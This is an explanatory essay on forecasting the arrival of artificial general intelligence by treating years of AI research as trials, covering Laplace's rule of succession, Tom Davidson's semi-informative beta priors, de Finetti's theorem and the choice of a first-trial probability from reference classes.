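# Modelling the time to artificial general intelligence as a sequence of independent trials

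## Forecasting AGI by counting failed attempts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. People who forecast its arrival usually poll AI researchers, extrapolate trends in computing power, or list the technical problems that remain. A simpler method ignores nearly all of that and treats the history of AI research as a series of trials. Each trial is one unit of effort, such as a year of work, that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with an estimate of that chance, revises it as failures accumulate, and calculates the probability that AGI arrives by a given year.

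Tom Davidson gave the method its fullest treatment in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His central estimate was about an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036, and the inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The definition of AGI above is his. It covers both a single system that does everything and a collection of narrower systems that do everything between them. Under its clause about cost, a machine that matched people at a hundred times their wages would still count as a failure.

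### The forecaster who went away in 1956

Davidson frames the question with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the beginning of the field of AI. AGI was among the field's aims from the start, because the workshop's organisers proposed to work on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Once a year, the isolated forecaster receives a short bulletin with the amount of effort that went into AI, measured in researchers and computation, and whether AGI exists yet. By 2021, it still does not. She must now decide what probability to give to AGI by some later year.

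Davidson's hypothetical forecaster has never heard of a chess program or a translation system, so she cannot judge how much of the work toward AGI is done or which steps remain. Davidson withholds this knowledge because he wants to know what a person could reasonably believe before taking a stance on such questions. The forecaster knows how long other ambitious projects have tended to take. She can therefore use what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases without examining the details of the case at hand.

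The result is a starting point, which the forecaster can revise once she comes out of isolation and sees what AI systems can do. Davidson concedes that for some people the evidence he leaves out is the most important. He also says that his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and the whole model depends on that distinction.

### A coin of unknown bias

In this model, each year is a coin toss. Heads stands for AGI, tails stands for a year without it, and *p* is the chance of heads on any one toss. To someone who knows *p*, the tosses are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every toss has the same chance of heads and no result changes the chance of another. If she knows the coin is fair, she still gives the eleventh toss a 50% chance of heads after ten tails in a row.

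Suppose instead that a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. She takes one without looking. Before any toss, her chance of heads is the average of the two, 30%. The first toss comes up tails. Since the 10% coin gives tails more often, the odds that she is holding it rise from even to 9 to 5, and her chance of heads on the next toss drops to 24%. After a second tails, it drops to 19%. After ten tails, it is barely above 10%, because she is almost certainly holding the 10% coin.

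The coin had the same *p* throughout, and only her estimate of it changed. So the trials in this model are independent only for someone who knows *p*, because anyone else should lower their estimate of the next trial's chance of success after each failure.

To someone who does not know *p*, the tosses are still exchangeable, a weaker property than independence. This means that the probability of a series of results depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order. With a coin from the drawer, heads followed by tails has a probability of 17%, and so does tails followed by heads. (Independent tosses with a 30% chance of heads would give 21%.) Exchangeability is a strong assumption for AI, because it makes a failed year in 1960, with a handful of researchers and very slow computers, exactly as informative as a failed year in 2015.

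Turning such a model into dates requires two more terms. The hazard is the chance that the next trial succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. For the coin from the drawer, it is 30% on the first toss, 24% on the second, 19% on the third, and it keeps falling. The survival probability is the chance that a given number of trials all fail. It is calculated by multiplying together one minus the hazard for each trial, so for two tosses it is 70% of about 76%, or 53%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is one minus the survival probability for the trials up to then.

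### The sunrise problem

The example of two coins in a drawer is easy because the forecaster knows which values of *p* are possible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a harder case. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that a person knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far.

The share of past days on which the sun rose is a poor estimate of the chance that it will rise tomorrow. After three sunrises in three mornings, that share is 100%, but three mornings do not justify certainty. The same method would be just as bad for AI, because after any number of years without AGI, it would put the chance of AGI at zero forever.

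Laplace began before the first morning, with the belief that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then revised that belief with each observation. The outcome is his rule of succession:

chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After three sunrises in three days the rule gives 4/5. After a thousand it gives 1,001/1,002, which approaches certainty without reaching it.

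The rule is easy to derive when every trial has failed. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its average over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is the survival probability after *n* trials, 1/(*n* + 1), which is one half after one trial, one third after two, and one quarter after three. The chance that the next trial also fails is the survival probability after *n* + 1 trials divided by that after *n* trials, or 1/(*n* + 2) divided by 1/(*n* + 1), which equals (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), which matches the rule.

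To make the formula easier to remember, Davidson supposes that two "virtual" trials took place before the real ones, one a success and the other a failure. The probability given by Laplace's rule is then the share of successes among all trials, virtual and real. He believes this way of remembering the formula goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

The rule is part of an old and continuing dispute about learning from experience. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about the unobserved. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, credit his question with prompting Thomas Bayes and Laplace to develop the first formal theories of such reasoning. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, review Karl Popper's objection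 that evidence cannot change the odds between two hypotheses if both make that evidence certain. For example, the hypotheses that AGI needs at least 100 years of work and that it needs at least 1,000 both guarantee failure up to 2020, so those failures should leave a forecaster's relative confidence in the two where it was in 1956.

Popper thought this result "shattering" for the idea that probability explains learning from experience. Other philosophers have disputed his wider case, and a forecaster can accept the arithmetic without accepting his conclusion. The result does mean that a record of only failures can rule out easy versions of the problem but cannot distinguish hard versions from very hard ones, so the forecaster's relative confidence in those depends on their starting belief. Martin and colleagues also caution that inferences about a model's unknown quantities have meaning only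 within that model, and that the model must be checked against reality separately.

### Sixty-four failures

For AI, Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial and counts from 1956. By 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the rule gives a probability of 1/66, about 1.5%, that AGI is developed in the next year.

The next 16 years run to the end of 2036. The chance that all of them fail is

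65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. (The product in Davidson's text runs on to 81/82, one factor too many for 16 years. That gives 0.79, which he rounds to 0.8, so his 20% stands.)

The hazard keeps falling over the forecast period. If the first 15 of those years also end in failure, the chance of success in the sixteenth is down to 1/81. Someone who knew that *p* was exactly 1/66 would not update on the extra failures and would forecast 22%. The gap between the two forecasts is small over 16 years and grows over longer periods.

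The choice of 1956 as the start date affects the forecast more. The count should start at the point before which failure, such as the absence of AGI in the Middle Ages, is little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Reasonable people can disagree about where that point is, and a later start raises the forecast because it leaves fewer recorded failures. In a sensitivity check in the version that Open Philanthropy published in 2021, Laplace's rule gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count begins in 1800, with the industrial revolution. The chance is 43% if the count begins in 2000, around when, by one estimate, enough computing power to match a human brain first became affordable.

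With the count fixed at 64, though, 20% is close to the maximum. Davidson points out in a footnote that even a forecaster who started out more optimistic than Laplace's rule implies would end up at about 20%, because the failures alone keep the estimate low. Starting out less optimistic does lower the estimate, and Davidson thinks forecasters should start out much less optimistic, because the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work.

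Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short wiki entry, does not accept that complaint. It compares the problem to guessing how long a building will stand. Someone who knows of other buildings should use that knowledge, but for someone who has never seen one, a naive guess would be wrong and still reasonable, because any other method would also go wrong with so little data. That is a fair defence of Laplace's rule for a person who knows nothing, but it does not apply to the forecaster who went away in 1956, because she had already seen plenty of research projects, and few of them succeeded in their first year.

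### How the approach developed

Before Davidson, Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, applied Laplace's rule to AGI. In 2013 they used it as one argument for a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice of their work, explains that they were forecasting something slightly different: when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires. They compared this to predicting when an aircraft will start to taxi rather than when it will take off. The rule also appeared in informal discussion, and the wiki entry links to one example on the Effective Altruism Forum.

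The year 2036 comes from a separate source, Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It gave background to a plan by Open Philanthropy, which he led, to make the risks of AI a major priority. Karnofsky gave a probability of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and said the cause would rank lower if he did not hold this view. He called the view moderately robust, and said he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% or more. He found surveys of researchers mostly off the cuff and thought trend extrapolation offered little to go on. Much of his estimate came from undocumented conversations, including long ones with a few technical advisers, and he did not expect a blog post to convey their force. He later made a firmer claim in *Forecasting transformative AI*,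 a post on his blog Cold Takes, giving more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Davidson picked 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's, though the two men were forecasting different things. Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, by which he meant AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI would very probably qualify, but so might a system that greatly accelerated science while lacking many human abilities. The probability of AGI is thus roughly a lower bound on the probability of transformative AI. The 20% from Laplace's rule, if it were reliable, would put the probability of transformative AI above Karnofsky's 10%. Davidson's own 8% is slightly below Karnofsky's figure but consistent with it.

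Three academics reviewed Davidson's report, and he published links to their reviews and his responses. A year later, the research organisation Epoch AI published a guide in diagrams, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). Davidson's main change to the older argument was to keep the trials but let the forecaster choose what Laplace had fixed: the chance of success on the first trial, how quickly failures lower that chance, the date from which to count, and what a trial is.

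## How a constant but unknown chance becomes a distribution of dates

Laplace's assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely fixes both the chance of success on the first trial and how quickly failures lower it. Davidson sets the two separately by starting from a beta distribution, one of a family of curves that spread probability over the values from 0 to 1. Statisticians and philosophers had already used beta distributions to generalise Laplace's rule, but he knew of nobody who had also varied the start date and the definition of a trial.

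### The beta prior and its update

A beta distribution has two adjustable numbers, which here count virtual successes (*v*) and virtual failures (*f*). The weight on any value of *p* is proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(f − 1)

With one virtual success and one virtual failure, both exponents are zero, so the curve is flat and the result is Laplace's rule. The average value of *p* under the curve is *v*/(*v* + *f*), the share of successes among the virtual trials, and this is the forecaster's chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is set to 1/*N*, the number of virtual failures must be *f* = *v*(*N* − 1), so choosing *N* and *v* determines the whole curve.

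For a given *p*, a trial fails with probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, each failure therefore multiplies the weight on that *p* by 1 − *p*, and after *n* failures the weight is proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(f + n − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with *n* added to the count of failures. Its average is the hazard:

hazard after n failures = v/(v + f + n) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

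The hazard's denominator starts at *N*, and each failure adds 1/*v* to it, where *v* is the number of virtual successes. Epoch AI illustrates this with a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then sees a hundred failures. Her hazard drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

Since the updated curve is again a beta curve, different histories can lead to the same belief. When *v* = 1, someone who started at 1/10 and saw ten failures gives the next trial a chance of 1/20, as does someone who started at 1/20 and saw none. Ten more failures would lower both estimates to 1/30. A forecaster who thinks the count should begin before 1956 can therefore keep 1956 as the start date and choose a larger *N*.

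### From the hazard to dates

With *v* = 1, the first trial fails with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, the second with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), and so on. The product of these fractions cancels as it did for Laplace's rule, which leaves

survival probability after n trials = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)

This equals one half when *n* = *N* − 1, so the median wait is *N* − 1 trials.

Davidson's central choice is *N* = 300 with one virtual success and calendar years as trials, a value he takes from the record of other ambitious projects. (Epoch AI's guide gives his first-trial probability as 4%, which is a slip, since 4% is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.) The hazard is 1/300 in the first year and 1/364 after the 64 failures up to 2020. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is

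(299 + 64)/(299 + 80) = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%. Someone who knew that *p* was exactly 1/300 would ignore the failures and forecast 5.2%. Sixty-four years without AGI thus lower the forecast by only one percentage point. They were not surprising years, because the model gave an 82% chance in 1956 that all of them would fail.

Over longer periods, the same formula gives a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years, up to 2056, and a 20% chance of no success after 1,200 years. The median date, calculated from 1956, is 2255. Calculated from the end of 2020, it is 2383, because the median further wait has grown from 299 years to 363. Each failed year makes the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the failure adds to the denominator. Davidson regards anything beyond one significant figure as meaningless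 precision.

The chance that AGI arrives in one particular year, as judged from the start, is the survival probability up to that year multiplied by the hazard in that year. For *v* = 1 this is

chance that the first success comes on trial n = (N − 1)/[(N − 2 + n)(N − 1 + n)]

For any *v*, the waiting time has a beta-geometric distribution. With *N* = 300, the chance that AGI arrives in the first year is 1/300. The chance that it arrives in the 299th year is about a quarter of that, because by then the hazard has halved and there is only about an even chance that AGI has not already arrived.

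### Why the hazard falls when p does not

Failures remove weight from high values of *p* much faster than from low ones. Sixty-four failures cut the weight on *p* = 10% to about a thousandth of its original value, roughly halve the weight on *p* = 1%, and reduce the weight on *p* = 0.1% by only 6%. When the forecaster rescales the weights to add up to one again, low values have a larger share than before. With *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, her probability that *p* is above 1% drops from 5.0% to 2.6%, and her probability that it is below 0.1% rises from 26% to 30%.

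Davidson describes a physical process with the same mathematics. Each run uses a value of *p* drawn at random from the beta distribution and continues until a trial succeeds. Out of a thousand such runs with *N* = 300, about 824 would still be unfinished after 64 trials. The average *p* is 1/300 across all thousand runs but 1/364 across the unfinished ones. Each run's *p* stays the same, but the average is lower among the unfinished runs because those with a high *p* have mostly finished.

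The fall in the hazard depends on how unsure the forecaster is about *p*. For any belief about *p*, one failure lowers the hazard by the variance of *p* divided by the chance of that failure. For the two coins in the drawer, with *p* of 50% and 10%, the variance is 0.04. Dividing this by the 70% chance of tails gives 0.057, which is the drop from 30% to 24%.

If the forecaster is certain of *p*, the variance is zero and the hazard stays constant. This is the ordinary geometric distribution, which the beta-geometric distribution approaches as *v* grows without limit. Davidson rejects the ordinary geometric distribution for AGI. He argues that a forecaster may reasonably start at 1/300, but not still be at 1/300 after 10,000 years of failed effort.

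### How many virtual successes

Two forecasters can both give the first year a chance of 1/300 for different reasons. One has records of many similar projects and is confident that *p* is near 1/300. The other has little idea what *p* is, and 1/300 is the average of a wide range of possible values. A run of failures should lower the second forecaster's estimate more, and *v* represents this difference.

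A high *v* would be right if AGI clearly belonged to one class of projects that were all about equally hard, but *v* should be low if AGI has looser links to several classes whose members vary a good deal in difficulty. Davidson credits this idea to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. It supports a low *v* but does not determine how low.

He does that by asking which updates look reasonable. The table shows the hazard for someone who starts at 1/100, and then the 2036 forecasts under two values of *N*.

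| Virtual successes | Hazard after 50 failures (start 1/100) | Hazard after 100 failures (start 1/100) | AGI by 2036, N = 100 | AGI by 2036, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% |

With *v* = 0.1, fifty failures cut the hazard to a sixth of its initial value, although they would not greatly surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year. That update would suit a person who knew in advance that AGI was either very easy or very hard. With *v* = 10, a hundred failures barely lower the hazard, although someone who put the annual chance at 1% should find them somewhat surprising, since the probability of that many failures in a row is about 37%. An update this small would suit a person with many close precedents.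 Davidson thinks the forecaster of 1956 is in neither position. He finds the updates most reasonable at *v* = 1, then at 0.5, and prefers the range between them.

He also gives some weight to the shape of the curve near zero. He thinks *p* is more likely to lie between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000, and a beta curve with a low first-trial probability has this property only if *v* is at most 1. Setting *v* to exactly 1 is also practical, because *N* − 1 is then the median wait and people find medians easier to judge.

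None of this is proof, and Davidson expects readers to differ, though he would be surprised if many preferred values far outside the range from 0.5 to 2. The choice makes little difference at *N* = 300, where moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a percentage point. It matters more when the starting chance is higher and the date is later. At *N* = 100, the same move lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

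A forecaster could instead fix the total number of virtual trials, counting both successes and failures. Davidson decided against this because the same total means different things at different values of *N*. With 20 virtual trials, ten failures in a row lower a hazard of 1/2 to 1/3, which is a cautious update. They also lower a hazard of 1/500 to 1/750, even though a forecaster who started at 1/500 expected those failures. With *v* fixed at 10, ten failures still lower 1/2 to 1/3, but they lower 1/500 only to 1/501.

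### The long tail, and the chance of never

A lower *v* also makes very long waits more likely. The table gives the survival probability for *N* = 300.

| Years of effort | v = 1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% |
| 300 | 50% | 58% |
| 600 | 33% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 17% |
| 20,000 | 1.5% | 9% |
| 150,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

(Davidson prints 0.02% for the last entry under *v* = 1, which is ten times too small, as are his later entries in that column.) With *v* = 0.5, the median wait grows from 299 years to about 448.

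The gap between the columns widens because, after a very large number of failures, the hazard is close to *v*/*n* and hardly depends on *N*. Survival probability then falls in proportion to 1/*n* raised to the power *v*, so quadrupling the number of years cuts it to a quarter when *v* = 1 and to half when *v* = 0.5. The tail follows the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed for the whole forecast.

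In a Pareto tail, the chance of success over the next stretch of time depends only on how long that stretch is compared with the time already spent. With *v* = 1, a project that has failed for a thousand years has an even chance of finishing in the next thousand. With *v* = 0.5, the median further wait is three times as long as the wait so far. (Davidson says twice, which is one divided by the hazard and not the median.)

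He thinks this behaviour is right for the tail, where the long record of failure is the main reason for doubt, but wrong near the start, where people had reason to expect a hard problem before anyone had failed at it. With *N* = 300, 2020 is still near the start, and the chance of AGI in the following 64 years is 15%. Laplace's rule, which has *N* = 2 and reaches its tail almost at once, gives about 50%.

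When *v* is 1 or less, the tail is heavy enough to make the average wait infinite, so the median is more useful. Davidson has no strong intuitions about the tail and finds the range in the table broadly acceptable.

However heavy the tail, a forecaster who uses a beta distribution is certain from the outset that AGI will come if the trials continue for ever, because the distribution puts no weight on *p* = 0 exactly. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss the same flaw in Laplace's treatment of general laws. Under his rule, the probability that the sun will always rise stays at zero, however many sunrises have been observed.

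In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed repairing Laplace's rule by giving the general law some probability of its own. Applied to AGI, his version would put half the initial probability on AGI being impossible and spread the other half evenly over the values of *p*. After ten failed trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next eleven also fail, while Haldane's version gives 23/24, or about 96%.

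Davidson makes the same adjustment but gives less weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster with *N* = 300 and *v* = 1 starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible, the failures up to 2020 raise that belief to 23%. Her forecast for 2036 is then 3.2%, compared with 4.2% if she had given no weight to impossibility.

### De Finetti's theorem

The derivation so far assumes that *p*, the true chance of inventing AGI in a year, exists. Many people will find that odd, because nobody can rerun 1957 to see how often AGI is invented. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that a forecaster can use the model without believing that *p* exists.

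In the words of Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, exchangeable beliefs about infinite sequences of this kind "can be represented as mixtures of independent coin tossing experiments". If someone has exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of successes and failures, then there is a distribution over *p* such that, for every particular series of *n* results with *k* successes,

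probability of the series = average over p of p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

She may never have thought about *p*, but her probabilities are the same as if she were repeatedly tossing a coin of unknown bias. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) surveys his work on both exchangeable sequences and the foundations of probability. The two are connected because de Finetti took probabilities to be degrees of belief, as Davidson does, and the theorem shows that the unknown chance can be treated as a way of organising those beliefs.

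The theorem requires an endless series of trials, so it does not apply to a search of five boxes, one of which holds a prize. The prize is equally likely to be in any of them, so the order of results makes no difference, but the chance of success rises after each failure, from 1/5 to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. No mixture of coins behaves like that. For AGI, part of the endless series is imaginary, since nobody would go on trying to invent it after succeeding, but the forecast uses only the probabilities of unbroken runs of failure.

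If a forecaster's beliefs are exchangeable, the theorem guarantees that they match some distribution over *p*, but not that the distribution is a beta. Davidson uses the beta because it is easy to update. The theorem also doesn't show that her beliefs should be exchangeable in the first place. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, is troubled by a related step, de Finetti's suggestion that chance is credence made objective. To Schwarz, this suggestion seems to assume that rational beliefs have a symmetry that he thinks they should not have.

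### Why the hazard can never rise

Every beta-geometric distribution has a falling hazard. Replacing the beta curve with any other distribution over *p* cannot produce a rising hazard, because the hazard never rises when the trials form a mixture of i.i.d. series.

Let *S*(*n*) be the survival probability after *n* trials, and let E[ ] stand for the average over her beliefs about *p*. As in the derivation of Laplace's rule,

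S(n) = E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

The chance that trial *n* fails, given that all earlier ones failed, is *S*(*n*)/*S*(*n* − 1). The hazard is one minus this ratio, so it cannot rise as long as the ratio never falls:

S(n)/S(n − 1) ≤ S(n + 1)/S(n)

Multiplying out gives the condition to prove:

S(n)² ≤ S(n − 1) × S(n + 1)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result, states that for any two quantities *X* and *Y*,

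(E[XY])² ≤ E[X²] × E[Y²]

Let *X* = (1 − *p*)^((*n* − 1)/2) and *Y* = (1 − *p*)^((*n* + 1)/2). Then *XY* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, *X*² is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and *Y*² is (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1). Their averages are *S*(*n*), *S*(*n* − 1) and *S*(*n* + 1), so the inequality is the condition to be proved.

The coins in the drawer satisfy this inequality. For them, *S*(0) = 1, *S*(1) = 0.7 and *S*(2) = 0.53, and 0.7² = 0.49 is less than 1 × 0.53. Once a trial has failed, the two sides can be equal only if the forecaster is certain of *p*, in which case the hazard is constant. Otherwise the hazard falls with every failure. The proof does not assume a beta distribution, so it also covers Haldane's version, which puts separate weight on *p* = 0.

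### What the model cannot express

The survival probability declines and the hazard cannot rise, so their product, the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year, declines too. When each trial is a calendar year, the most likely arrival year is always the next one. Davidson acknowledges that his framework therefore cannot express the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after.

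It is possible to work out how much belief the model allows for those two decades. Seen from the end of 2020, the chance that the first success falls in the years 2051 to 2070 is, for a given *p*,

(1 − p)^30 − (1 − p)^50

The chance that AGI arrives from 2051 to 2070 is largest, at 18.6%, when *p* is about 2.5% a year. Being uncertain about *p* cannot raise it further, because the result is an average of the chances for different values of *p*, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. A forecaster who gives those twenty years 18.6% must also give a 54% chance that AGI comes before 2051. With *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, the chance for 2051 to 2070 is 4.5%, less than the 5.2% for 2021 to 2040.

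Davidson does not think this is much of a loss for someone who has been in isolation since 1956, because she has no grounds for singling out two decades of the twenty-first century. The familiar curves that do single out a period also have problems. In an example he takes from Fallenstein and Mennen, the hazard under a normal distribution (the bell curve) keeps rising in the tail, so a forecaster who had watched five hundred years of failure would grow more confident of success with each further year.

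The restriction is a bigger problem for someone who has good reason to believe in a deadline. Davidson makes this point with amounts of computing power, but it also holds for years. Suppose a forecaster at the start of the field is 90% sure that AGI will take no more than a century. With *v* = 1, that requires (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + 100) = 0.1, so *N* is about 12, and AGI is more likely than not within the first 12 years. If she is 95% sure, it is more likely than not within six. Because the tail is so long, leaving little probability beyond the century requires putting most of it in the early years. Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone with such a deadline. A forecaster who expects the hazard to rise needs either trials that come faster in later years or a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order.

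## Choosing the chance of success on the first trial

Laplace's rule sets the first-trial probability at one half. The probability of no success in ten trials is then 1/11, so, as Davidson points out, the rule gives AGI a 91% chance in the first ten years of effort. The Jeffreys prior, a well-known alternative to Laplace's flat prior, does little better. It has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so it also starts at one half, and it gives AGI an 82% chance in the first ten years.

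The failures since 1956 lower the forecast but don't fully offset the early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But a forecaster in 1956 also knew that ambitious projects usually take a long time, and accounting for that lowers her forecast for 2036 as well.

The failures since 1956 count against the rule. Someone who adopted it that year would have put the chance of the 64 failures that followed at only 1.5% (1/65), whereas someone who started with a 1/300 chance of success on the first trial would have put it at 82%. The 20% forecast for 2036 therefore depends on a starting belief that made the actual history very unlikely.

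Another fault is that the rule's early predictions depend on how long a trial lasts. With two-year trials, the first decade holds five trials, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 83%. With one-month trials, it holds 120, and the chance is 99%, even though nothing about AI differs between the two calculations. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length, so a forecaster who counts in months must give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first month.

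By 2020, the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 19.5% with two-year trials, 19.8% with one-year trials and 20.0% with monthly trials, because the failures so far outweigh the differences in starting beliefs. A change to the model that only stops the forecast depending on trial length will therefore leave it at about 20%.

### Fixing the chance over a stated period

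Davidson's repair is to choose the chance of success over a period that people can form a view about, such as 20 years or a century, and to work backwards to 1/*N*. With one virtual success, the survival probability after *m* trials is (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *m*). If the forecaster wants a chance *q* of success within those *m* trials, then

N − 1 = m × (1 − q)/q

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years. With yearly trials, *N* − 1 is 20 × 9 = 180, so the first-trial probability is 1/181. With monthly trials, *N* − 1 is 240 × 9 = 2,160, so the first-trial probability is 1/2,161. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly trials. Both equal about 6.2%, because switching to months multiplies the numerator and denominator by twelve.

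Working backwards from a period also makes the number of virtual successes less important. A forecaster who wants roughly a 50% chance of AGI in the first hundred years needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success, but closer to 1/50 with half a virtual success. Her forecasts for 2036 are 8.9% in the first case and 8.0% in the second. If she had kept 1/100 when she moved to half a virtual success, her forecast would have dropped to 6.4%.

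### The time-invariant rule

*A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the dependence on the unit of time without requiring a new judgement from the forecaster. It illustrates the dependence with a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who treats the past decade as one trial gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of passing without an earthquake. Her assistant, who divides the past decade into ten yearly trials, gets 11/21, or about 52%.

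Their solution, which they credit to Eric Neyman, is to keep dividing. Suppose nothing has happened for *T* years, and the forecaster cuts those years into *k* equal trials. The next *t* years then hold *kt*/*T* trials of the same length. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that they all fail is

(k + 1)/(k + 1 + kt/T)

As *k* grows, the two ones cease to matter, and the expression approaches

chance of no success in the next t years = 1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t)

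For the earthquakes, with ten years behind and ten ahead, this gives exactly one half.

Replacing the chance per trial with a rate of success per year, λ, gives the same formula. If successes arrive at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λt). Sevilla and Erdil show that a weight proportional to 1/λ is the only starting belief about λ that stays the same when the unit of time changes. It puts as much weight between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. After *T* years of failure the weight is e^(−λT)/λ, which is still infinite near zero, so the forecaster would conclude that success will never come. To avoid this, Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success, which multiplies the weight by λ and leaves e^(−λT). The chance of no success in the next *t* years is then the average of e^(−λt) under that weight, which is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

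They also derive the formula from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. They consider only programs that print *k* zeros and then ones forever, and give each a weight of about 1/*k*². After *T* zeros, the chance of at least *t* more is again *T*/(*T* + *t*) if *T* is large.

Sevilla and Erdil do not apply their rule to AGI, but it can be applied to the 64 years without success from 1956 to the end of 2020. The chance that the next 16 years, to the end of 2036, also pass without AGI is 64/80, so the chance of AGI by then is 20%. The median further wait is 64 years, which puts the median date in 2084.

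The forecast is still optimistic, and almost the same as under Laplace's rule. In Davidson's notation, *T*/(*T* + *t*) is the survival formula without the *N* − 1 virtual failures, so only the observed failures count against early success. One year into the work, this formula would have given AGI a 91% chance within the following ten. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs badly when people have reason to expect a long wait and have not yet waited long. They call Davidson's approach a solid choice when information about similar projects is available, although they would like a more rigorous argument for his number of virtual successes.

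### What serious scientific fields have achieved

To find a value for 1/*N*, Davidson collects several reference classes, groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect. He derives a value or a limit from each class and weights it by how relevant he thinks the class is. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he notes that scientific and technical research has produced many impressive advances over the last few centuries, but that developments as transformative as AGI would be are very rare.

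The class he considers most informative is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. A technology counts as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. In a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists ten successes. Physicists knew nothing of the electron in 1895 and had completed the standard model of particle physics by 1970. Chemists went from Lavoisier's definition of an element in 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871. Biologists needed only the 30 years from 1927 to 1957 to work out how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. The average for the ten is 78 years. (In the main report Davidson counts eleven examples, with a median of 75.)

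He takes three values from this record:

- **Lower bound, 1/3000.** He thinks it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance in a hundred years of sustained effort, or less than 1% in thirty. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives about those figures. He adds that the bound should probably be 1/1000, which gives 9% in a hundred years.
- **Optimistic estimate, 1/50.** If AGI resembles the quicker successes on the list, it has an even chance of arriving within about 50 years.
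- **Conservative estimate, 1/300.** This gives a 25% chance in a hundred years.

The conservative estimate is lower partly because AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may also require thousands of specialised systems, and that work could easily take more than a century. The largest adjustment is for selection. Davidson chose examples he knew had succeeded and left out the many projects that failed, so he divides the first-trial probability by three.

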